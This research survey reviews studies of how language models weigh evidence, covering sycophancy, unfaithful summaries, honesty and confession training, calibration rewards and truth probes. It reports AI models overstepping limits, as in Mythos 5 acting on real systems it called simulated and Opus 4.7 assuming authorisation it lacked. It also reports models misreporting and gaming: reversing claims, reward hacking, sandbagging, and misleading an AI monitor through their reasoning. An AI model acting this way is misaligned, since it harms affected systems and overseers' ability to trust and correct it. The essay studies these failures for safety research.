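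Whether Opus 5 was *too* stubborn depends on how confident it was to begin with. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts the model. If the model was 80% confident in its own answer, Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

and it should switch. If it was 95% confident, the same calculation gives about 0.68, and it should keep its answer. Asking for the model's confidence before the source speaks would show whether it was stubborn or had good grounds.

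Shapira and colleagues looked for a common cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they picked out 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. These models seem to use some of the same mechanisms to give in to users and to learn from evidence. If so, sycophancy about facts is at least partly a problem with how models weigh evidence. Excessive praise for a user's work may be a different problem, since the researchers found no consistent sign that it shares these mechanisms.

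### Reporting a document the model disagrees with

A model can also use evidence well itself but distort it when passing it on. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional research reports. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which models would accept in one version and reject in the other. They asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise the documents, and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

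Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It was faithful to about 99% of the documents it agreed with and about 67% of the others. The wording was otherwise the same, so an inability to summarise can't explain the difference. The gap also mostly disappeared for subjects on which models have no firm view, such as disputed historical and political questions.

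Rejecting the claims may have been rational, since a single report should not outweigh a great deal of contrary evidence, however official it looks. The fault was in the summaries, which misled readers about what the documents said, and some models gave no sign that they had changed anything. Tulu-3 70B is an open model with published intermediate versions. After training on example answers, it faithfully reported 91% of the safety-related documents and reversed the claim in 6%. After further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it faithfully reported 36% and reversed 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 1% of such claims but refused to summarise 47% of the documents, which is much easier for a reader to notice.

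Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches models that repeating a harmful claim is far worse than summarising badly. This explanation fits the timing well, and it would mean the models fail because of motivation. More reasoning often made the failure worse. Llama-3.1-70B's gap grew from 26 to 41 points when it reasoned before answering. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned first, it faithfully reported only 10% of the documents it disagreed with and 42% of those it agreed with, because it often decided that a document must be a parody or a thought experiment. Those last cases look more like misplaced suspicion than harm avoidance.

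Follow-up questions could show whether a model misread a document or misreported it. After each summary, researchers could ask the model what the document concluded and, separately, whether that conclusion is true. If the model reversed the conclusion in its summary but identified it correctly when asked, it would have read the document correctly and put another goal ahead of reporting it accurately.

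### Evidence that the surroundings were real

The most detailed case of a model's task competing with the evidence comes from four incidents in 2026. Anthropic or its evaluation partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulated cybersecurity exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the models' behaviour to a sincere mistake about where they were. By September, the company had concluded that some of the models had read the evidence in a biased way, and that it should not have inferred their beliefs from what they said they believed.

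During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 received many outputs indicating that its surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed each output on its own to fresh copies of the model, which rated 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. The original model clearly treated the outputs as real in only 1% of its steps. It described them as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and did not address whether they were real in the other 27%.

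The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It doesn't show that the whole difference was bias, because the copies hadn't seen the instructions, and being told that one is in a simulation is evidence too. Suppose the instructions justify 95% confidence in a simulation, and each sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet. One sign should raise the probability that the surroundings are real from 5% to about 10%. Five independent signs should raise it to

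32 / (32 + 19) ≈ 63%

So even a model that initially relied on its instructions should eventually have revised its conclusion, if the signs were independent. They may not have been independent, because someone who builds a convincing simulation will fake many details at once. It would be fairer to compare against fresh copies given both the instructions and the accumulated evidence, but not the record of what Mythos 5 had already done.

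Other experiments point more directly to motivation. Anthropic replayed the incident from several points, changed the evidence and watched what the model did next. In replays from one of these points, stronger signs of reality raised the share in which Mythos 5 said that its surroundings might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with its plan about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live and on the public internet reliably stopped it from continuing by the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

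Mythos 5's answers about possible harm changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. When Anthropic interrupted to ask about such harm, the model admitted the possibility 27% of the time if told its answer was private, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Its decision to continue may have a separate explanation. It may have considered the new signs, still thought a simulation more likely, and accepted a substantial risk of harm. In that decision, its use of evidence would be tolerable and its attitude to risk would be the problem.

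Privacy affected Mythos 5's answers, unlike in Shapira and colleagues' study, where the audience made no difference. Their models were answering exam questions, and a correct answer didn't conflict with any other goal. Mythos 5 was partway through a plan that an honest answer might have ended. Even so, both of its rates were low, so the audience can't explain most of its denials. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity found only weak hints of unexpressed doubts.

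Momentum may explain part of the behaviour. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. This resembles the drift that He and colleagues measured, in which a model's own earlier output influences its later reasoning.

An internal research model provides a cleaner test of motivation. It spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet. It read 31% of its observations as signs of reality, while a fresh copy read 66% of them that way. The original target of its task had gone offline, and it had no permitted way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the incident with a command for ending the task without penalty, the model always used it within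 four turns of losing its target. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. Pressure to finish evidently affected its behaviour. Researchers could test whether the pressure also affected how it read the evidence by offering the same way out and asking the model, before it decided whether to leave, how likely it was that its surroundings were real.

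Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It accepted that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to proceed. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation. It could answer the question correctly but almost never raised it itself. A model could follow Bayes' rule and still make this mistake, because the rule covers how to respond to evidence the model receives but not which questions it should investigate.

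Biased reasoning can also mislead another model that reads it. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. The monitor had no plan of its own to protect, so this looks like poor weighing of evidence. It could recognise what the actions suggested, but it gave too much weight to an assurance from the model it was checking.

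## Whether training for truth changes how models use evidence on new tasks

Developers may be able to train away some of these failures, but the guarantee holds only if the improvement carries over to tasks that training never covered. Higher accuracy on a new task is only weak evidence of this, because a model can become more accurate by getting used to a question format or guessing better. A better test is to change the evidence and check whether the model's confidence or choices change to match. Few experiments do this and also compare the model with a copy given the same amount of some other training, which matters because extra training can change a model's behaviour whatever its content.

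### Updating in an artificial language

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) describes an early experiment in which the researchers controlled all of their models' training data. They used an artificial language that could state only whether one of 200 items ranked above or below another. They built 60 training sets, each containing 100,000 texts by 15 simulated authors whose views were internally consistent but differed from one another's, and trained a small language model on each set alone. To measure a model's belief that item A ranked above item B, they hid the word for "above" and recorded the probability the model gave it.

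Models trained on consistent texts still had inconsistent beliefs. Some broke more than 15% of the rules that link beliefs such as "A is above B" and "B is above C" to "A is above C". Betz and Richardson then had each model write texts based on its strongest beliefs and trained it on those texts, which removed many of the inconsistencies.

Next, they gave the models a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept self-training came to believe it fully and revised related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The match was only rough because the models also changed their conditional beliefs, which conditionalization leaves fixed. In Kearl's terms, they partly rewrote their plans for thinking instead of carrying them out. Models trained on the new statement without self-training also accepted it, but their other beliefs became badly inconsistent.

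Betz and Richardson directly measured how models use evidence, and the copies without self-training gave them a useful comparison. But the training objective was agreement with a model's own beliefs, which could all be false. The test also differed very little from training, since the new statement was in the same language and about the same 200 items.

### Correct answers and a Bayesian's answers

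*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the guarantee's central question. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three new flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. Each user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The model never sees these preferences, and its only evidence about them is the user's earlier choices.

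Most models barely used that evidence. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, was right 37% of the time after both one round and five, when guessing would give 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51% over the same rounds, while a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly went from 58% to 81%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds helped much.

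Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of three small models in two ways. Some copies learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted, which is a simple form of training for truth. Others learned from the Bayesian program, whose recommendations fit the evidence but were often wrong. The researchers tested both kinds on new flights, hotels, and shopping for real products with long descriptions. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the final round.

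| Task | Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
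| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Training on correct answers improved the use of evidence. The simulated users' preferences for flights were random, so a model that ignored their choices could do no better than guess. The copies trained on correct answers did much better than guessing, and they improved from round to round. Some of the improvement carried over to hotels, which were not part of the training. Defenders of the guarantee would expect this result. Instrumentalists would too, because learning from a user's choices had raised the model's score throughout training.

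Surprisingly, the copies trained on the Bayesian's answers did better on every task, even though many of those answers were wrong. Training to predict the correct flight should in principle teach the same lesson, because the best prediction gives each flight its real probability given the user's earlier choices. But one correct answer gives little information about that probability. When the user's choices leave two flights almost equally likely, the oracle's answer is still the right one, which no one could have worked out from the evidence. The Bayesian's recommendation depends only on the evidence, so it is probably easier to learn from. An objective can therefore reward following the evidence and still teach it inefficiently.

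Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The original models did well with these users from the start but didn't improve over the rounds as they received more information about them. Both kinds of fine-tuned copy did improve. People have predictable preferences, such as for cheaper flights, so a model can often guess correctly without using information about the individual. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is using that information.

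*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that looked more closely at the same models. On new flight questions, the Gemma copy trained on the Bayesian program's answers agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either copy, which is how it should be. When the Bayesian-trained copy disagreed with the program, it leaned more strongly towards the program's second choice than the other copy did.

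The researchers also applied simple classifiers to each copy's internal activity to estimate what it had registered about the user's preferences. They then calculated which flight the Bayesian program would recommend given those estimates. The Bayesian-trained copy did about as well as its information allowed, but the copy trained on correct answers did not use all the information it had about the user. When the researchers transferred the Bayesian-trained copy's beliefs into the other copy, that copy's recommendations improved but were still worse than the Bayesian-trained copy's. So training for correct answers may teach a model to extract information from evidence without teaching it to use that information fully, at least in a model this small.

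### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested whether rewarding a model's stated confidence has lasting effects. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The objective that came closest to rewarding the Bayesian norm marks each answer right or wrong and subtracts the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that another proper scoring rule can replace the Brier penalty if its penalties have an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model can score better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

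Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The model received eight paragraphs with each question, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They trained a comparison copy on correctness alone, then tested both copies on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, common sense and graduate-level science. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

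| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correct answers improved calibration on HotpotQA but worsened it on the other datasets, which is a serious problem for any version of the guarantee that relies on such rewards. The Brier penalty cut calibration error on the other datasets by more than half compared with the model rewarded only for correctness, but the error was still seven times as high as on HotpotQA. On those datasets, the model trained with the penalty also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

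A model can reduce its calibration error just by sounding less sure of everything, without getting better at telling when its evidence is good. To check for this, one can measure how often a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. On the other datasets, this happened 50% of the time for the copy trained only for correctness, which is no better than chance, and 68% of the time for the copy trained with the Brier penalty. So some ability to tell good answers from bad ones carried over.

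Changing the training reward reduced error on other datasets more than changing the prompt did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the copy trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The copy trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.26 even when told to skip the analysis.

A repeat of the experiment used 15,000 maths problems as the training data. On five datasets from other subjects, the calibration error was 0.25 for the model trained with the Brier penalty and 0.49 for the model trained without it. One version, first trained on a few hundred written examples of how to analyse uncertainty, had an error of 0.18, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. A model can therefore become better calibrated on new subjects while answering fewer questions about them correctly.

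These figures measure confidence and accuracy, so they show only indirectly how models use evidence. As with Tan and colleagues' data, asking each question with and without the crucial paragraphs would test this more directly.

Forecasting questions would also make good training data. Developers can ask about events that happened after a model's training data ends, so the model cannot have memorised the outcomes, and those outcomes supply the correct answers. But this training would reward the use of evidence about events, so researchers would still have to test whether the habit extends to other subjects. The Martingale Score from He and colleagues, which measures drift towards a model's first opinion, would suit this test well. They found the strongest drift on contested questions, which have no outcome to score. If training on forecasts reduced that drift, it would have changed how the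 model reasons on questions where its answers could not be rewarded for truth.

### Training models to be honest

Honesty training instead rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not those beliefs fit the evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports that the study covered 32 models and that the most effective remedy was fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52% on tests unrelated to the training prompts, and to 65% when the researchers also added certain instructions to the prompt.

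*Spilling the Beans*, described in the same digest, trained GPT-4.1 on just 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes, then gave it hidden objectives in more complex tasks and questioned it about them. On a scale where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms, the model's answers scored 0.98, up from 0 before training. However, it still pursued its hidden objectives and was honest about them only when questioned.

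*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested general honesty fine-tuning on Qwen3 models that their developers had censored. The training made the models answer truthfully more often. It also made Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking slightly better at recognising its own false answers, but the larger Qwen3-32B did not improve at this.

Africa and Pfau (2026) show in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* that results like these need a comparison with training on false answers. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of 400 bloggers from their writing, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy of the model on the transcripts with correct answers and another on the same transcripts with the final answers reversed. Then they asked both copies about subjects that the Chinese state censors.

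Both copies gave the official Chinese framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. Since training on falsehoods had the same effect as training on the truth, the truth of the answers cannot explain the drop. If Africa and Pfau had trained only the first copy, learning to tell the truth about bloggers would have seemed to make the model more truthful about politics. They found the same pattern in a second model, Gemma 3 27B.

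The reversed answers may have taught the model a mistake rather than a lie, so Africa and Pfau selected 34 false answers that came with persuasive reasoning. In 74% of these cases, a simple classifier recovered the blogger's real gender from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model often had the right answer available. Training on the 34 answers made the model slightly more likely to repeat official framing, but no more likely to lie under pressure in a separate test.

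This makes a rise in honesty hard to interpret without a copy of the model trained on the same prompts with different replies. It does not undermine Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's training examples were explicitly about honesty and so were much closer to its tests.

Another method trains models to resist misleading cues. Google researchers (also covered in the November digest) rewarded models for giving the same answer whether or not the user had suggested a wrong one. The share of cases in which models resisted such suggestions rose from about 73% to 90%. But an objective that rewards ignoring opinions does not distinguish worthless opinions from informative ones. Shapira and colleagues found that models that resist users also tend to resist reliable sources, so anyone using this method should check that the model can still learn from people who are right.

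### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) introduced a way to train models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts. After finishing a task, the model writes a "confession" about whether it complied. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, separately from performance on the task. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* explains that the researchers added this step to a quarter of GPT-5's training tasks. A model that cheats on a task keeps the reward for cheating and can earn another for admitting it.

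Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect models to confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. Suppose also that a confession that hides the cheating would fool its own grader half the time. A true confession can point to the exact line of code that cheats, which is easy to check, so the grader might accept it 80% of the time, making honesty the better choice. This is the kind of conditional incentive instrumentalists describe, and it disappears if the grader is more likely to accept a lie than the truth.

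One test of this idea used a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. During training, the grader got worse at detecting violations in the model's answers. The same grader also judged the model's confessions, yet their accuracy eventually rose to nearly 100%, so the model was reporting failures that the grader would often have missed.

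Confession training also affected results on new tests. In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, OpenAI tested the model on 12 kinds of misbehaviour, and it confessed at least half the time in 11 of them. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later version of the training, using tests unlike the training tasks. After training, when the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

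One test, which involved sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), had the opposite result. The model sandbagged because the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say why.

Models were more likely to confess falsely when they were confused about what they had done than when they had misbehaved on purpose. So confession training seems to help models report what they have already noticed. It would do less for a model like Mythos 5, which kept describing a real network as a simulation, because a model that misreads the evidence can sincerely repeat the mistake in its confession.

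In later work, reported in August 2026, Anthropic prompted open models to lie in 12 settings, then trained them to answer whether they had lied. The training covered half the types of lie. The models did well on those types but failed to generalise to the rest. OpenAI may have had more success because it trained on a wide range of tasks, though the two projects also used different models and asked different questions.

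*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that many models trained to lie may not believe the opposite of what they say. If so, making such a model give true answers may not make it more honest. A related post, *Did you lie*, reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes confesses to things it was never trained to do, such as having hidden goals, and that it did so on 17–27% of the questions in three datasets. A high confession rate can therefore mean that a model will admit to anything. OpenAI's results withstand this objection fairly well, because when the model had not misbehaved, it usually said so or didn't mention the matter, both before and after training.

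### When dishonesty spreads

If the effects of training for truth can spread to new tasks, the effects of training for bad behaviour might too. The strongest evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, which *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to score well without doing the task. For example, a model can write a program that exits early so that its tests appear to pass.

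The researchers gave a pre-trained model some documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic that were vulnerable to them. Once the model used the tricks in more than about 2% of attempts, it also behaved worse on every other test. It gave deceptive answers about its goals, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. When asked to write programs to detect reward hacking, it produced ones that were only 65% as effective as normal. Copies that the researchers penalised for reward hacking did not get worse, so the programming training alone did not cause the change.

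Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Safety training that included agent tasks removed the misbehaviour.

Africa and Pfau found that false answers learned in training hardly spread beyond the training task. Cheating on programming tasks (reward hacking) did spread widely. One explanation is that a model learns something about its own character from cheating, but not from a wrong guess about a blogger. An experiment by the Anthropic and Redwood researchers supports this. They added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

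But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Africa and Pfau told their model to play a deceiver during training, the effects were not consistently in one direction. Africa and Pfau suggest that a model may also need a stable role and repeated success at hiding things to develop a general habit of deception.

If character is what spreads to new tasks, these results fit the view that good handling of evidence is part of a character better than the view that training for truth guarantees it. The goal of truth doesn't explain why permission to cheat on programming tasks should make a model more honest about its goals. But the study measured dishonesty and sabotage rather than handling of evidence, and a model can weigh evidence well and still be deceptive.

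### How far the effects reach

These experiments used different models and measures, so they support only a rough ranking of the shifts. The table starts with the shift where the effects of training seem to persist best and ends with the one we know least about.

| What changed after training | A main result | Did it measure the use of evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | After training on correct answers, Gemma's flight recommendations were 61% correct, up from 37% | Yes |
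| New subject | The same training raised its hotel recommendations from 37% to 53% | Yes |
| New format | The Brier penalty cut calibration error on other datasets from 0.46 to 0.21 | Indirectly |
| New incentive | Honesty training raised average honesty from 27% to 52% | No |
| Questions no evaluator can check | Confessions became accurate despite a grader that could not count well | No |

Qiu and colleagues provide the best comparison because they tested the same models on several of these shifts. Training Gemma on correct answers raised its score over the original model's by 24 percentage points on new flights, 16 on hotels and 7 on shopping. Training it on the Bayesian's answers gave gains of 39, 29 and 19 points, which shrank proportionally less. Llama's gains also shrank from task to task. Qwen was an exception, since training on correct answers helped it most with shopping, perhaps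 because the original model was so poor at it.

Models seem to have more trouble staying honest under new incentives than on new subjects. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gave models reasons to lie, and most lied more than a third of the time. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

Model size may help when training targets honesty directly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes a method in which a lie detector sends suspicious answers to trusted reviewers during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. But when the detector's training data differed from the data used to fine-tune the model, the detector could flag more honest answers than reviewers could check.

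Questions that no evaluator can check are the hardest to study, because researchers need the right answer to score a model. OpenAI's experiment with word counts comes closest to testing them, but its grader could still confirm many of the violations it had missed once the model pointed them out. Friedl and colleagues' theorems concern a harder situation, in which the evaluator would get the answer wrong and nothing in training reveals the mistake.

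### Testing a question that training never rewarded

Researchers could study that situation in a simulated world, where they know every fact but hide some from the training process. They could generate thousands of weather stations and train copies of one model to report temperature, rainfall and wind, but never reward an answer about sunshine. One copy would train on correct answers, another would also receive the Brier penalty, and a third would learn the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. A fourth would train on the same reports with the answers shuffled between stations, to reveal any effects of extra training that are unrelated to truth.

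The test would ask about sunshine before and after a warm reading, and the prompt would say how often such readings occur with and without sun. Models may start from different levels of confidence, so the researchers should measure the change in the odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a confidence of p. A reading with probability 0.6 in sunshine and 0.4 otherwise should multiply the odds by 1.5, wherever the model starts. A suitable score is

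(log odds after − log odds before) / log 1.5

A model that follows the evidence scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 7.3 |

If the copy trained on correct answers scored close to 1 on sunshine and the copy trained on shuffled answers did not, training for truth would have improved the use of evidence on a subject the training never covered. If both copies did equally well, the skill probably came from pre-training or from practice with the format.

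If the researchers then gave better instruments to stations that reported sunshine, a model with the unconditional motive that the guarantee requires should still score 1.

To test for evaluation simulators, researchers could base the training rewards for wind on a gauge that works perfectly throughout training but jams at zero during the test. The test prompt would reveal the fault and include other signs of a strong wind. A model that had learned to report the wind would use those signs, while an evaluation simulator, having learned to predict the gauge, would answer "no wind". Because the researchers built the simulation, they would know the true answer, even though the training evaluator would have marked it wrong.

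## Whether models represent truth in a general way

A model can pursue truth on every subject only if something inside it distinguishes truth from falsehood on every subject. Suppose the weather model had one internal state for whether claims about temperature are true and an unrelated one for claims about sunshine. Training that tied its answers to the first state could leave the second unchanged. A shared state would make it easier for truthfulness about temperature to extend to sunshine, so researchers have looked for one.

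### How a probe works

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to detect a property, such as whether the sentence is true. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction".

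Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is high when a sentence mentions things that usually go together, such as Paris and France, and the second is high when the sentence is true. You can get a probe's weights by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The table compares a probe trained on the first two statements with one trained on all four. A positive score means the probe classifies the statement as true.

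| Statement | True? | Activations | Score from the first probe | Score from the second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (3, 1) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−3, −1) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (3, −1) | 16 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (−3, 1) | −16 | 2 |

The first probe has weights of 6 and 2, so it relies mostly on association and gets both negations wrong. The second has weights of 0 and 2 and gets everything right.

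Researchers test a probe on statements that were not in its training data, preferably about different subjects. They often report its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0.

Even a probe with a perfect score only shows that the model's activations contain the information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe can extract the truth from activations that the model uses for something else, or not at all.

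### Early claims and doubts

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods on LLaMA 30B. In the first, probes trained on labelled statements correctly classified 81–83% of scientific statements but only 37–41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%. The second method used no labels and trained probes to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Those probes mostly learned to detect negation, and their accuracy was close to chance.

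More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann raised a deeper objection, that people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of. For these statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online, and a probe could be detecting any of those instead of truth.

Later that year, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) presented evidence that large models do have a general truth direction. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models they studied, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean. The probes were not simply detecting likely text. LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city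 of Paris is not in", even though it makes the sentence false.

Marks and Tegmark also added a truth direction to the model's activations while it processed false statements about Spanish words, then had it label the statements true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated the statements just like true ones, one direction scored 0.81. This suggests the model uses the direction when it judges truth. However, a direction for how likely a text was, derived from text that stated no facts, scored 0.68 on the same test, although it was bad at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this, and they accepted that their data could not separate truth from common belief.

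*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the results depend on which layer of the model researchers probe. In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, it ranked them well.

Probes still generalized poorly to harder questions. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model did represent the information, but in a different direction. This matters for the sunshine question, because the model can't recall the answer and has to work it out from the readings.

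### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides of this dispute were partly right. They propose that some directions in a model track truth on many subjects, some on a few, and some on only one. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using five types of truth.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
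| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

They also collected two unusual types of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or maths question, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie. They compared these cases with ones where the user favoured the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because they went against the instructions.

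Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the type it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both types of lie.

These failures are hard to interpret. A probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0 on expectation-inverted lying, because the "lies" are true, and a probe that tracked obedience to the prompt should score near 1. The actual score fits neither prediction. The sycophancy result may have arisen because the supposed expert sometimes persuaded the model. In those cases, the model's new answer was not a lie, and a truth probe should not have flagged it.

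A probe trained on all the types of lie together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one type fails to find it. But the probe might be combining several narrow directions. Suppose the weather model stored the truth of temperature claims in one number and the truth of sunshine claims in another. A probe that added the two numbers would work on both subjects, even if nothing in the model connected them. Accuracy on a type of lie absent from the training data would be better evidence of a shared state, and Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new types.

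The evidence for narrow directions is more straightforward. After removing the general directions from the activations, the researchers could still train accurate probes for individual types of truth, but these probes did little better than chance on other types.

To test whether the directions affect answers, Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along them while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the model's probability for the correct answer divided by its probability for a wrong one. On average, the narrow directions raised this ratio by about 5%, while the general direction, which tracks truth on many subjects, lowered it by about 7%. The effects are small, and the test may have been unfair to the general direction, because that direction also reflects sycophancy and the questions were all factual.

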